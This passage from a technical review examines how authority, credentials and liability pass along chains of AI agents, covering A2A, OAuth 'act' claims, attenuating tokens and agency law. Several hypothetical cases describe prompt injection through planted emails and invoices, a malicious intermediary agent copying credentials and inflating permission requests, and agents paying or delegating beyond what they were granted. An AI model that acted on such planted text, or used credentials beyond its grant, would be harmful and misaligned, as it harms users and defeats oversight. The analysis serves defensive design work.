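The review also gives a hypothetical example of a limit disappearing in a single hand-over. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email contains planted text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment or that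 the user had allowed only reading. The file agent in Malla and Siby's forum attack lost important context in a similar way.

Chains are easier to manage inside one company. Existing methods work well when a single organisation's login system covers the users, the agents and the tools, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. When agents delegate to other organisations, there is no such shared system, so a service at the end of the chain would need a way to verify the entire path back to the user, which A2A does not provide.

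### A credential request from an unknown agent

Lotfi and colleagues call this weakness multi-hop identity loss, and they describe how an attacker in the middle of a chain could use it to collect credentials. In the traveller's case, the attacker controls B:

1. The traveller logs in to A and delegates the task. A passes it to B under A's own credentials, so B receives no verified information about the traveller.
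2. B delegates part of the task to C.
3. C needs a credential for a service outside the chain, here the calendar, and pauses in the "authorisation required" state.
4. B pauses its own task in the same way, and the request reaches A. The protocol provides no field for the original user, the chain or the agent that first asked.
5. A forwards the request to the traveller, to whom it appears to come from A.
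6. The traveller obtains the credential from the calendar company. A2A gives that company no information about which agent wants the credential or how many agents stand in between.
7. The credential travels back down the chain to C. B keeps a copy and uses it later for its own purposes.

A paused task can include a short explanation, such as a note that reading the calendar requires approval. But the agents in the chain write that text, and B can change it before passing it on. B could even invent the whole request without contacting C, since neither A nor the traveller can trace its origin.

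The theft in the last step would fail if the calendar company sent the credential straight to C, because B would have nothing to copy. The A2A specification does recommend a separate channel for credentials, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that the specification's rule on protecting credentials cannot be enforced in a long chain, because the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive them.

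Some software has also sent credentials through the conversation itself. An early version of the A2A specification had the client obtain the credential separately and then send it in a later message. If the remote agent was acting as a go-between, the credential could travel as ordinary data. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for version 0.3 of the protocol, looks for the user's access token in the message body. An intermediary could read the token in both designs, though neither document reports a theft.

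### Permissions that grow on the way up

A request for approval can also change as it passes through the chain. Lotfi and colleagues call this scope amplification and list it as a separate weakness, which they trace to the same part of the specification. They classify it as an elevation of privilege, where someone gains more rights than they should have. They do not explain it in detail, but the traveller's case suggests how it could work.

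C asks to read Thursday's calendar entries. B changes this to a request to read and edit the whole calendar, then passes it to A. A never saw C's request, so it can't compare the two. The traveller approves because it seems reasonable for a familiar assistant to ask for the calendar while planning a trip. B now has the wider permission, but it gives C the Thursday entries as requested, so C has no reason to suspect that B changed the request.

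Under the current working draft of A2A, AGNTCY reports, an agent must not assume by default that a credential obtained during a pause also covers later messages on the same task. A dishonest agent can ignore this rule, and the calendar service cannot use the protocol to detect that B has exceeded its approval, because A2A does not define the scope of an approval.

### A signed history and a credential for one holder

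Lotfi and colleagues propose that every request for approval carry a signed record of the original user and the agents the task has passed through. A could then show the traveller that the request came from C through B. The calendar company could see the same record before issuing anything.

They would also restrict the credential in two ways. An audience restriction names the service that may accept a token, so a token for the calendar would not work at the traveller's bank. This alone would not stop B from using the token at the calendar. A sender constraint ties the token to a private key, and anyone presenting the token must prove they hold that key. If the calendar company ties the token to C's key, B can copy the token but cannot use it. The company has to know which key belongs to C, so this protection depends on a reliable record of who asked.

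Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to define these measures because every participant has to enforce them. OAuth already has standards for both restrictions, so A2A's designers would mainly have to specify how agents pass the record along and require them to use it.

A signed record would not show whether C should get the credential. B's operator could run a second agent under another name and have it ask for the calendar. The signatures would be genuine, and the traveller would have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar name. AGNTCY argues that whoever approves such a request needs to see both the goal they delegated and the specific action an agent is now requesting. Its identity service can notify a person on their registered device, naming the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. That check covers a single hop, and AGNTCY's plan to connect it with A2A's chain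 of paused tasks is still a proposal.

### Acting as the user or for the user

A record of the chain also has to show how an agent relates to its user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation, where the agent appears as the user, from delegation, where it appears as itself, acting for the user.

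If C impersonates the traveller, its requests appear to come from the traveller. The token may still be narrow, short-lived or valid for a single use, so C does not necessarily get all of the traveller's access. But the calendar service cannot apply stricter rules to agents than to people, because the requests do not show that an agent is calling. The service's log will show the traveller reading the calendar. South reports that services often record agents' actions this way, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who did what and who was responsible if something went wrong.

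If the traveller delegates to C, the token identifies both the traveller and C. The calendar service can refuse requests from agents it does not trust, and its log can show that C read the calendar on the traveller's behalf. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation for this reason. Older services may not support such tokens, so South suggests a gateway that exchanges them for the plain API keys those services accept. The gateway can log both identities, but the service behind it receives only the key.

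In the A2A example, A logs in to B as itself, and as far as B can verify, A is acting on its own behalf, so the login is neither impersonation nor delegation in this sense.

Even when an agent acts for someone, the token may not record this explicitly. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, an essay by McGuinness addressed to OAuth's standards group, describes services that infer delegation from context, from a private convention about the token's subject field, or from the name of the application that requested the token. If a token lists the traveller as its subject and "planning-agent" as the application, one company may conclude that an AI agent is acting for the traveller, while another may treat the application like a phone app that the traveller is operating by hand.

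McGuinness considers such guesswork tolerable inside one company's product but not between companies. In explicit delegation, the token has a separate field for the acting agent, so the receiver does not have to guess.

### How "act" records three hops

In OAuth, an agent that needs a token for the next service sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the user it is asking for and one representing the party that will act. The server checks both and may issue a new token that keeps the user as its subject and names the actor in a field called "act". At the next exchange, the server can record the new actor in that field and place the previous one inside the new actor's entry.

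After the task has passed from the traveller through A, B and C, the token that C presents to the calendar service might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "sub": "traveller@example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "traffic-agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "routing-agent-B",
      "act": {
        "sub": "planning-agent-A"
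      }
    }
  }
}
```

"iss" identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" the service that may accept it, and "sub" the traveller. The outermost "act" entry identifies the current actor, C. Earlier agents are nested inside it, with the first, A, at the deepest level.

The standard does not guarantee that a token will look like this. If an agent sends only the token that represents the user, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both tokens, the server may decide not to record the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft for the same standards group, says that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to use "act" across the different kinds of token that agents carry between organisations, and tries to supply one.

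The standard also requires the calendar service to consider only the token's outer fields and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors in the chain as "informational only." If the calendar company learned that an attacker controlled B, it could find B's name in the token and log it, but refusing C's request for that reason would violate the standard.

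B therefore has to be checked earlier, when B or C asks the authorisation server for a token, which the server can refuse to issue. An optional field in a token, "may_act", names a party authorised to act for the user, and the server can consult it before approving an exchange. The standard leaves the policy for these checks to whoever runs the server.

The calendar service also has to rely on that server's record of the chain. The nested entries have no signatures of their own, and the server normally signs the token as a whole. If the server leaves out B by mistake, or an attacker takes control of the server, the calendar service will receive a false history with a valid signature.

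### What a delegation_chain claim would add

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed record in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, an Internet-Draft by contributors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. The draft would add a field, which OAuth calls a "claim", named delegation_chain to the token. The "act" entry would still identify the current agent, while delegation_chain would hold one record for each hand-over between agents.

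| | Nested "act" | Proposed delegation_chain |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded for each hop | The agent's identity | Both agents and the time; optionally, the permission passed on and a readable summary |
| Signatures | Normally one, on the whole token | The authorisation server's on every record; the delegating agent's recommended as well |
| Role of earlier hops in access decisions | None | The service checks every hop |
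| Limit on what an agent may pass on | None | No more than the agent received |

When C presents its token, the calendar service would check the signature on each record and confirm that the records form an unbroken sequence. It would compare the permissions from hop to hop, then trace the chain back to the token that the traveller originally approved. If it could not verify that starting point, it would have to reject the request. The draft also recommends a default maximum of five hops.

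The second signature, made by A, protects against a dishonest or compromised authorisation server. With only the server's signature, an attacker who controlled the server could invent a hand-over from A to B. If A also has to sign, the attacker needs A's private key, and A's operator cannot easily deny a hand-over that took place. But the draft only recommends this signature, so a service that accepts records without it lacks this protection.

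Other parts of the proposal are unfinished. The description of the delegated permission is optional, although the service needs it to check that the permission has not grown. One passage requires each permission to be strictly narrower than the last, while another allows it to stay the same. The draft's example uses a single authorisation server with a record of all the agents, which is simpler than a chain across several companies. The document dates from March 2026 and was due to expire on 18 September unless renewed.

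Surapani and colleagues find that several early proposals for agents share the aims of preserving the chain, narrowing permissions at each hop, tying authority to a task and leaving evidence for auditors. They caution that this is a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. They also note that there is no agreed way to describe a task's limits that is precise enough for software to enforce and still understandable to users.

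### Why a complete record does not limit the agents

The sample token with three nested actors accurately records how the task reached C, but it does not contain the traveller's condition about Thursday, so C can read the whole year's entries. An "act" claim only identifies an agent, so it cannot show that A had permission for one day and passed on permission for the whole year.

An authorisation server can issue a narrower token at each exchange, and Jones and colleagues suggest limiting tokens' scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but their standard does not require each new token to be narrower. A server could issue C a token for reading and editing the calendar, list A, B and C correctly, and still comply with the standard. An investigator could later use the list to find out who was involved, but the calendar service would already have accepted the changes.

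Liu and colleagues include a rule that permissions may not grow from hop to hop, but their sample token shows what can go wrong before that rule applies. A user confirms the message "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The first agent then passes on permission for cart and inventory operations, and the second passes on permission to check the stock of one item. A note in the token records that the user asked for cart management and that an agent interpreted this to include the inventory. The second delegation is meant to be narrower than the first, but the user may never have intended to approve either inventory permission.

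The sample also shows why it may be hard for a service to compare permissions automatically. The first policy allows "inventory_op", while the second allows "inventory_check". A person would probably guess that checking stock is an inventory operation. Software that compares the names literally would find that the second agent had passed on a permission it never received.

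## Who is responsible for an action several delegations down

A complete record of a delegation chain can identify every agent that handled a task without settling who is responsible for the result. Four questions are easily confused: who caused the action, who authorised it, who could have prevented it, and who must pay for the harm. In a chain that crosses several companies, each may have a different answer.

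Suppose the traveller asks the planning agent to book three days of airport parking for no more than $60. The planning agent sends the dates and the price limit to another company's parking agent. The parking agent delegates the order to a third company's purchasing agent but leaves out the dates and the price limit. The purchasing agent buys a non-refundable annual permit for $2,400 and charges it to the traveller's card. No attacker is involved, and all three companies built their agents on models from outside developers.

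### One purchase, four questions

| Party | Caused it? | Authorised it? | Could have prevented it? | Might have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Only by asking for parking | Three days, up to $60 | By approving every purchase in person | Yes, at first, because the charge is on the card |
| Planning company | By choosing the parking agent | Passed on the traveller's limits | By supplying a card with a $60 cap | To the traveller, depending on its terms |
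| Parking company | By dropping the limits | Ordered parking without limits | By passing the limits on | To the planning company, for exceeding its instructions |
| Purchasing company | By buying the permit | Had only the parking company's order | By confirming large, final purchases | Possibly, if it lacked sensible spending controls |
| Model developers | Perhaps, if a model's error dropped the limits | No | In part, through training | Only if someone can trace the loss to a defect in the model |
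| A2A's maintainers | No, beyond defining the message format | No | In part, by requiring a field for limits | Unlikely |

A2A has no operator who could stop a message, because agents contact each other directly and the project only publishes the specification. A company that ran a broker or a payment network between agents would have more control, and there would be a stronger case for making it bear some of the loss.

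The authorisation column is clear only because the traveller named a price. South points out that clicking a button clearly shows intent, whereas an agent must infer from text, images or speech how much authority the user meant to give. If the traveller had just asked for "somewhere to park", the planning company could argue that the annual permit was a poor choice but still within its instructions.

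Authority to act is also separate from responsibility for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls the lasting link between an agent and the person who answers for it "ownership", and a temporary right to act "delegation". In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She still owns the agent after the permission expires. The parking case is more complicated because the traveller granted the authority but owns none of the three agents.

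Prevention depends on information, which is spread across the parties in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know the failure modes that arise further back in its supply chain, and that nobody has all the information. The planning company could still have prevented this loss without seeing the other agents, by setting a spending limit on the card.

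*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability, where a principal is responsible for harm its agent causes within the scope of their relationship, from negligent supervision, where the principal is responsible for its own failure to train or supervise the agent. Under vicarious liability, a court could make a company pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

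*Acting with AI* (2026) considers a similar purchase, in which an agent asked to arrange speaking opportunities and meetings at Davos commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. Under the paper's proposed test, the user is liable only if they controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent chose. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate and agree to payments without spending caps or a confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay may share the blame. The traveller would have a strong defence under this test, because they set a limit and approved nothing beyond it. However, a court would rely on the agent's log of instructions, searches, negotiations and approvals, and in the parking case three companies each hold part of that record.

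### Subagents in the law of agency

The law of agency governs people and companies that act on behalf of others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this law concerns three parties: the principal, the agent, and the third party the agent deals with. An agent must stay within its actual authority. If it does, the principal must indemnify it, meaning cover its losses.

The permit seller, the third party here, knew nothing about the $60 limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) discusses "apparent authority", a doctrine that protects such third parties. If a principal's conduct makes it reasonable to believe that an agent has authority, the principal may have to honour the deal even though the agent exceeded its instructions. The seller could argue that a valid card made the order look genuine. If that succeeded, the traveller would owe the seller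 $2,400 and have to recover it from someone in the chain.

Under agency law, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for its principal. An agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint one.

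In this case, these rules sensibly place the loss on the parking company, which dropped the limits. The planning company answers to the traveller for everyone below it, then claims against the parking company for exceeding its instructions. The purchasing company stayed within the order it received, so it can ask the parking company to indemnify it.

That result depends on the companies being agents in the legal sense. A business that sells parking reservations may be a supplier or an independent contractor, in which case its contract matters more than the rules on subagents.

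Treating the software as the agent is much harder. The Restatement's subagent is a person, and software cannot legally make promises, own money or be sued. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer. In a chain of three AI agents, a court therefore has to look behind each agent to the company that runs it to find anyone who can owe the traveller anything.

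Software also lacks the incentives that agency law relies on. A human buyer who might lose their job has a reason to question an order for a year's parking. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that the prospect of such consequences makes human delegation more stable before anything goes wrong, whereas the consequences of an AI system's mistake fall afterward on the people around it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly describes a model that may know a great deal of law but never experiences its consequences. Liability may give developers a reason to train a model to be cautious, but that incentive works through the company, often long after the purchase.

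Another difficulty is whether each agent had permission to subcontract. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the authorisation of each delegation as decisive when one AI agent passes work to another that already exists. Agency law presumes that an agent may not appoint subagents, but an A2A agent can normally pass a task on without telling its client, so the traveller may never have knowingly allowed a purchasing agent to take part. The planning company could put a general consent in its terms of service, which might satisfy the rule but would tell the traveller very little.

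*Governing AI Agents* also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the start of the chain, and whose interests it should put first if the two conflict. The second question could matter in the parking case if the parking company earned a commission on annual permits. The purchasing agent has no verified link to the traveller, so in practice it would follow the parking agent's instructions.

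*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead borrows from contract law. It models an agent's permissions on the legal delegation of a duty, in which a delegator assigns the duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. The comparison shows that a token defines what an agent may do but omits what its operator owes and to whom. In the parking case, the traveller is the obligee and the planning company is the delegator. Ibrahim and Li, however, make the user the delegator and use their conditions to decide whether an agent may access something. Their system could stop an improper action, but it would not settle a claim for compensation.

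### Current rules in the EU, California and Singapore

The EU AI Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one professionally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Articles 25 to 27 as allocating obligations along the value chain, including those of deployers of high-risk systems. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, and an agent that books parking would probably not count as high-risk.

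Each of the three companies could be the provider or deployer of its own agent. But this division has no separate role for a company whose agent is brought in by another company's agent during a task, so it does not settle which company is responsible for the whole chain. The Act also does not decide who compensates the traveller. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, so the traveller would have to rely mainly on contract, national law and the EU's rules on defective products.

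California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The purchasing company therefore could not defend against a claim by arguing that its agent chose the annual permit on its own.

It could still argue that it could not have foreseen a limit that nobody sent, or that the parking company was more at fault. The statute expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which fits the text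 better. AB 316 removes one excuse, but the traveller must still establish a claim against someone.

AB 316's wording is broad enough to cover the model developers and all three companies, and it could cover the traveller if the seller sued. A2A's maintainers probably fall outside it in that role, because the definition of artificial intelligence reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* requires a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which a protocol specification doesn't do. AB 316 has no rule for delegation between organisations and leaves courts to divide the fault.

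Singapore's framework covers more of the chain. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January 2026 and published an expanded version in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) takes as its central principle that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, stay accountable for what the agents do. The framework advises deployers to write obligations on matters such as security, performance and data protection into their contracts with outside parties. If an outside agent is too opaque, the deployer should ask for disclosures, narrowly scoped keys and access logs, or restrict what the agent can reach. IMDA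 also recommends that permissions be non-transferable by default and that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments. Either measure might have prevented the parking purchase.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create further agents, and that testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. In one of its case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD avoids the problem by confining agents built into vendors' software to the vendor's own platform by default. The framework's section on allocating responsibility covers outside parties that a deployer works with and can bind by contract. It does not explain who is responsible for the actions of the purchasing company, with which the planning company has no agreement.

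### The deployer nearest the harm

One way to fill these gaps is to hold the purchasing company liable because its agent placed the order. The company decides which tools the agent has and could have required confirmation for a large, final purchase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down an agent probably has enough control to be held liable for its acts. The rule is also practical because the last agent in a chain is often the easiest to identify.

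But the last company may know the least about what the user wanted. The purchasing company received no dates and no limit, and it could verify only the parking agent. If it had to pay whenever an order exceeded the original instructions, it would have to trace every order back to a customer it cannot identify. The parking company, which had the limits and didn't pass them on, would pay nothing unless a contract or another rule made it reimburse the purchasing company.

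### The party that began the chain

Liability could instead fall on whoever started the chain, since that party chose to delegate and expected to benefit. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this view by giving the end user "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services. But it qualifies this heavily by also making each component responsible for what it accepts from the one before it and requiring the AI agent to shield the user from harm.

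This is hard to defend as a rule about users. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) doubt that a user can reasonably audit a distant subagent. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control is in the chain mainly to absorb liability. Delegation would save little effort if the traveller had to approve every step to avoid paying.

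The objection is weaker if the planning company counts as the party that began the chain. The company chooses its partners, can cap payments, and can spread occasional losses across its customers through prices or insurance. It still cannot inspect what the parking agent does, so it would have a reason to deal only with companies it already knows.

### Liability shared by contract

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. If the purchasing agent causes a loss, the planning company claims against the parking company, which then claims against the purchasing company. Each party is accountable for the whole task it accepted, including any part it subcontracted. In the parking case, the parking company's claim would probably fail because the purchasing company followed the order it received. The loss would then stay with the parking company, as it does under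 the rules on subagents.

One party can often sue another for negligence without a contract between them, although courts in many places restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. The paper's claim that the first party cannot hold the third liable without a contract is therefore too broad.

A chain of contracts can fail at any link. If the parking company is insolvent, or its terms exclude liability, the planning company cannot recover the money. Agents that meet through open discovery may have no suitable contract at all. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A gives agents no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before a task begins. The seller and anyone else outside the chain have not agreed to the contracts' terms.

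For long chains, they propose a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Irreversible actions would need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones. In the parking case, the parking agent would have reached a firebreak before hiring the purchasing agent.

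With the first option, the traveller would know whom to pursue, but only the parking company could accept the liability, and it would have to put a price on the conduct of agents it cannot inspect. The second option requires the request to reach the traveller unaltered, which A2A does not guarantee. The paper also suggests that agents post a financial bond before starting work and risk losing it if the client successfully challenges the result within a set period. The paper reports no trial of these design proposals. Google, which created A2A, also has a commercial interest in making delegation between companies workable.

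### Proof of authorisation and payment mandates

A different approach makes liability depend on what each party can prove it had permission to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that every delegation be verifiable, partly because it is uncertain how agency law will adapt to AI. For purchases, the evidence could be a payment mandate, a signed statement that authorises an agent to spend money on a principal's behalf. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) standardises these mandates.

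If the traveller had signed a mandate for $60, a payment service that enforced it would have refused the $2,400 charge and prevented the loss. If the service had let the charge through, the mandate would be strong evidence that the traveller had not approved it. Tomašev and colleagues see mandates as a useful part of a liability firebreak because they limit the possible loss and leave a record that the signer cannot easily deny.

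A signed mandate can also work against the user. If the traveller had signed a $3,000 mandate for the whole trip, the permit would have fallen within it, and the same record would suggest that the traveller had agreed to pay. The signature would show that the agent was allowed to spend the money, but not that the traveller wanted a year's parking or that the agents had passed on the request correctly. If courts treated mandates as conclusive, companies would have a reason to ask for broad ones, and losses from their agents' mistakes would shift to the people who signed.

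AP2 also does little after a bad payment. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it does not check the quality of the work, hold the money until the task is complete, or provide a way to recover it. Many harms also involve no payment. When Unit 42's financial assistant disclosed a user's conversation, a spending mandate would not have prevented the leak or shown who was responsible.

Mandates therefore work better as evidence within one of the other arrangements than as a complete rule. In the parking case, the most workable combination is for the planning company to compensate the traveller and then recover the money from the parking company. The mandate would help show that the purchase went beyond what the traveller had authorised, and the messages between the companies would show which one dropped the traveller's limits. The traveller would not have to investigate companies they never chose.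 This arrangement also makes hiring an unfamiliar agent more expensive for the planning company, which bears the loss if that agent's operator cannot pay.

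## Tokens whose permissions can only shrink

A payment mandate can cap what one agent spends, but a task often passes through several agents, and each needs some authority for its own step. Scope narrowing, known technically as attenuation, means that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. Several designs from 2026 build this rule into the token, so a service at the end of the chain can check that the rule was followed without trusting the agents in between.

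The idea comes from capability systems, in which a program can use a resource only by presenting an unforgeable token for it. Hardy's compiler would not have overwritten the billing records if it had accepted only file names that came with the user's own write permission. An agent gets the same protection when it acts under a token made for the current task instead of its own standing access.

### The rule for each hop

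A token can be described by three values. S is the set of calls it permits, where a call is a tool together with particular arguments, such as a payment of $120 to one supplier. The token expires at time e, and r is the number of further hops it allows. When an agent derives a child token from a parent, three conditions must hold:

```
S(child) ⊆ S(parent)
e(child) ≤ e(parent)
0 ≤ r(child) ≤ r(parent) − 1
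```

The first line means that the parent must permit every call the child permits. Each condition carries over from one hop to the next, so the last token cannot permit anything the first did not. A service still has to check every hop, because a $400 token fits within a user's $500 grant but breaks the rule if the agent that issued it had received only $300.

The first condition needs an ordering of scopes, and that ordering is only partial. Neither "up to $300 to any supplier" nor "up to $500 to Acme Paper" fits within the other, so the holder of one cannot derive the other. Their overlap is "up to $300 to Acme Paper". In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), software builds each child token from the overlap between the parent's permission and the agent's request, so the child's permission fits within the parent's whatever the agent requests.

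*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that uses a simpler rule. A delegated token must keep exactly the same action and resource as its parent. Its lifetime and call budget may stay the same or shrink, and its remaining delegation depth must fall. Software can check this easily, but an agent cannot narrow a token for one kind of payment to a single supplier.

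### Deciding whether one scope fits inside another

Numeric limits and lists are easy to compare. A ceiling of $300 is narrower than one of $500, and a list of two suppliers is narrower than any longer list that contains both.

Free text has no such ordering. Suppose a user asks an agent to "sort out the office supplies", and the agent passes on "restock the printer room". Most people would accept the second task as part of the first, but "replace the old printer" is less clear. A language model could classify each case, but an attacker's text might change its answer, and two companies' models might give different answers.

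Niyikiza (2026) excludes such judgments in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. Anyone who adds a new type of limit to this format must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes, gives the same answer in every implementation, and never accepts a child that allows more than its parent. A token could carry a description of the task, but the service would not use that description to decide whether the scope had narrowed.

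Tool names cause similar trouble, as "inventory_op" and "inventory_check" did in Liu and colleagues' sample token. Under Niyikiza's draft, services compare tool names as exact strings, without adjusting capital letters or looking up aliases, so a child can keep or drop a parent's tool but not rename it. If one company calls its tool "send_payment" and another calls an equivalent tool "transfer_funds", a permission for the first does not cover the second. Two unrelated tools may also both be called "search", in which case a permission for one would cover the other. Niyikiza recommends naming tools with full web-style addresses to prevent this.

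Asor's draft uses dotted names and allows a wildcard at the end. A permission for "inventory.*" covers "inventory.check" but not "inventories.check". This works only if everyone arranges their tools in the same hierarchy. A wildcard also covers tools that a company adds later, so an "inventory.*" permission that was harmless when granted would cover "inventory.delete_all" if someone created that tool.

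Checking a path by comparing text can allow access to the wrong folder. The path "/data/reports/../payroll" begins with "/data/reports/", but the ".." moves up one level, so the path leads to "/data/payroll". Niyikiza gives an example of a path limit that resolves such steps before comparing. Asor's draft has a "prefix" limit that, taken literally, would accept the path and leave the tool to catch the problem.

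A cautious rule will sometimes reject a child token that is narrower than its parent. If the parent permits any payment up to $500, a child that permits only payments of exactly $100 or $200 is narrower. But Niyikiza's draft does not permit comparing a range with a list, so the service must reject the child. The agent can instead issue two tokens, one for exactly $100 and one for exactly $200.

### A $500 grant and two attempts to exceed it

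At 10:00, a user lets an office agent make payments of up to $500 for 60 minutes and allows two further delegations. At 10:10, the office agent gives an invoice agent a 20-minute token for payments of up to $300 to Acme Paper. At 10:15, after reading a planted instruction, the invoice agent tries to pay Acme $400. It then writes a $350 token for a transfer agent.

| | User's grant, held by the office agent | Invoice agent's token | Token for the transfer agent |
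|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $500 | $300 | $350 |
| Supplier | Any | Acme Paper | Acme Paper |
| Expires | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:25 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Niyikiza's format, the limits in the invoice agent's token could look like this:

```json
{
  "make_payment": {
    "amount":   {"constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 300},
    "currency": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "USD"},
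    "supplier": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Acme Paper"}
  }
}
```

The user's token has the same three entries, with a maximum of 500 and a "wildcard" for the supplier, which accepts any value. It needs the wildcard because once a token limits one argument of a tool, the service rejects any argument that the token does not name. This stops an agent from adding an argument that nobody considered. It also means that a child token must name exactly the same arguments as its parent. If the user's token had left out the supplier, the office agent could not have restricted payments to Acme, even though that would seem to narrow the permissions. Asor's rules let a child add such limits freely.

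When the invoice agent tries to pay $400, the payment service finds that both tokens are genuine and that the second is narrower than the first. It still rejects the payment, because $400 exceeds the $300 limit in the invoice agent's token. The user's higher limit does not apply, because the invoice agent is acting under its own token.

The $350 token fails a different check. The invoice agent can write and sign it without anyone's permission. The signature is valid, the expiry is early enough, and one delegation was left. But when the transfer agent presents the token, the payment service compares it with its parent and finds a maximum of $350 where only $300 was available. It rejects the whole chain, so the transfer agent cannot use the token even to pay $50. Software following Asor's method would instead have taken the overlap of the $300 and $350 limits and produced a valid token for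 $300.

Even if the invoice agent had issued a proper $300 token, the transfer agent could not have delegated further, because any fourth token, even for $1, would fail the depth check. Niyikiza's draft expresses this limit as a number of hops, so the user's token would contain the number 2. The user's token would contain 3 under Asor's draft, which counts every token in the chain, including the first. A developer who copied the number from one format to the other would allow one delegation too many or too few.

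The amounts in this example apply to each payment, not to the total.

### Asking a server for a smaller token

In token exchange, an authorisation server does the narrowing. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. The office agent sends the server its own token and asks for one that lets the invoice agent pay Acme up to $300 until 10:30.
2. The server confirms that the office agent's token is valid and compares the request with it.
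3. If the request is within the limits, the server signs a new token for the invoice agent.
4. The invoice agent presents this token to the payment service, which verifies the server's signature and the token's limits. It has no chain to check.

To get a $350 token for the transfer agent, the invoice agent would have to ask the same server, which should refuse to issue it.

The server makes the comparison in the second step only if its policy calls for it, because Jones and colleagues' standard does not require the new token to be narrower. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, requires a "delegation server" to confirm that each new permission is a strict subset of the old one. An agent therefore cannot hand over its whole permission unchanged. Niyikiza allows an agent to do so because it may want to pass a complete job to another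 process.

Sweeney's server also keeps the user's underlying passwords and tokens in a vault. When an agent requests an operation, the server performs it with the stored credential and returns only the result. This lets agents work with older services that do not support delegation, and an attacker who compromises an agent cannot steal the underlying credentials from it. But a misled agent can still ask the server to do anything its delegation token permits.

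A flaw in token exchange that became known in February 2026 also influenced Sweeney's design. According to Sweeney, a compromised agent can send the server a user's token and an actor's token from different delegations, and the server may then sign a token recording a hand-over that never happened. In Sweeney's protocol, the server signs a receipt for every hop. The receipt identifies both tokens and both agents and records the reduced permission, so an investigator can trace a token back to the user's original consent.

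Every hop requires a call to the server, so nobody can delegate if the server is down. Sweeney accepts this in return for being able to cancel a delegation immediately. A server that holds many users' credentials is also an attractive target. Agents from different companies have to agree on whose server to trust, which is hard in the open networks A2A was designed for.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

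An agent can also narrow a token's permissions without contacting a server. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this with tokens called macaroons, named as a variation on web cookies.

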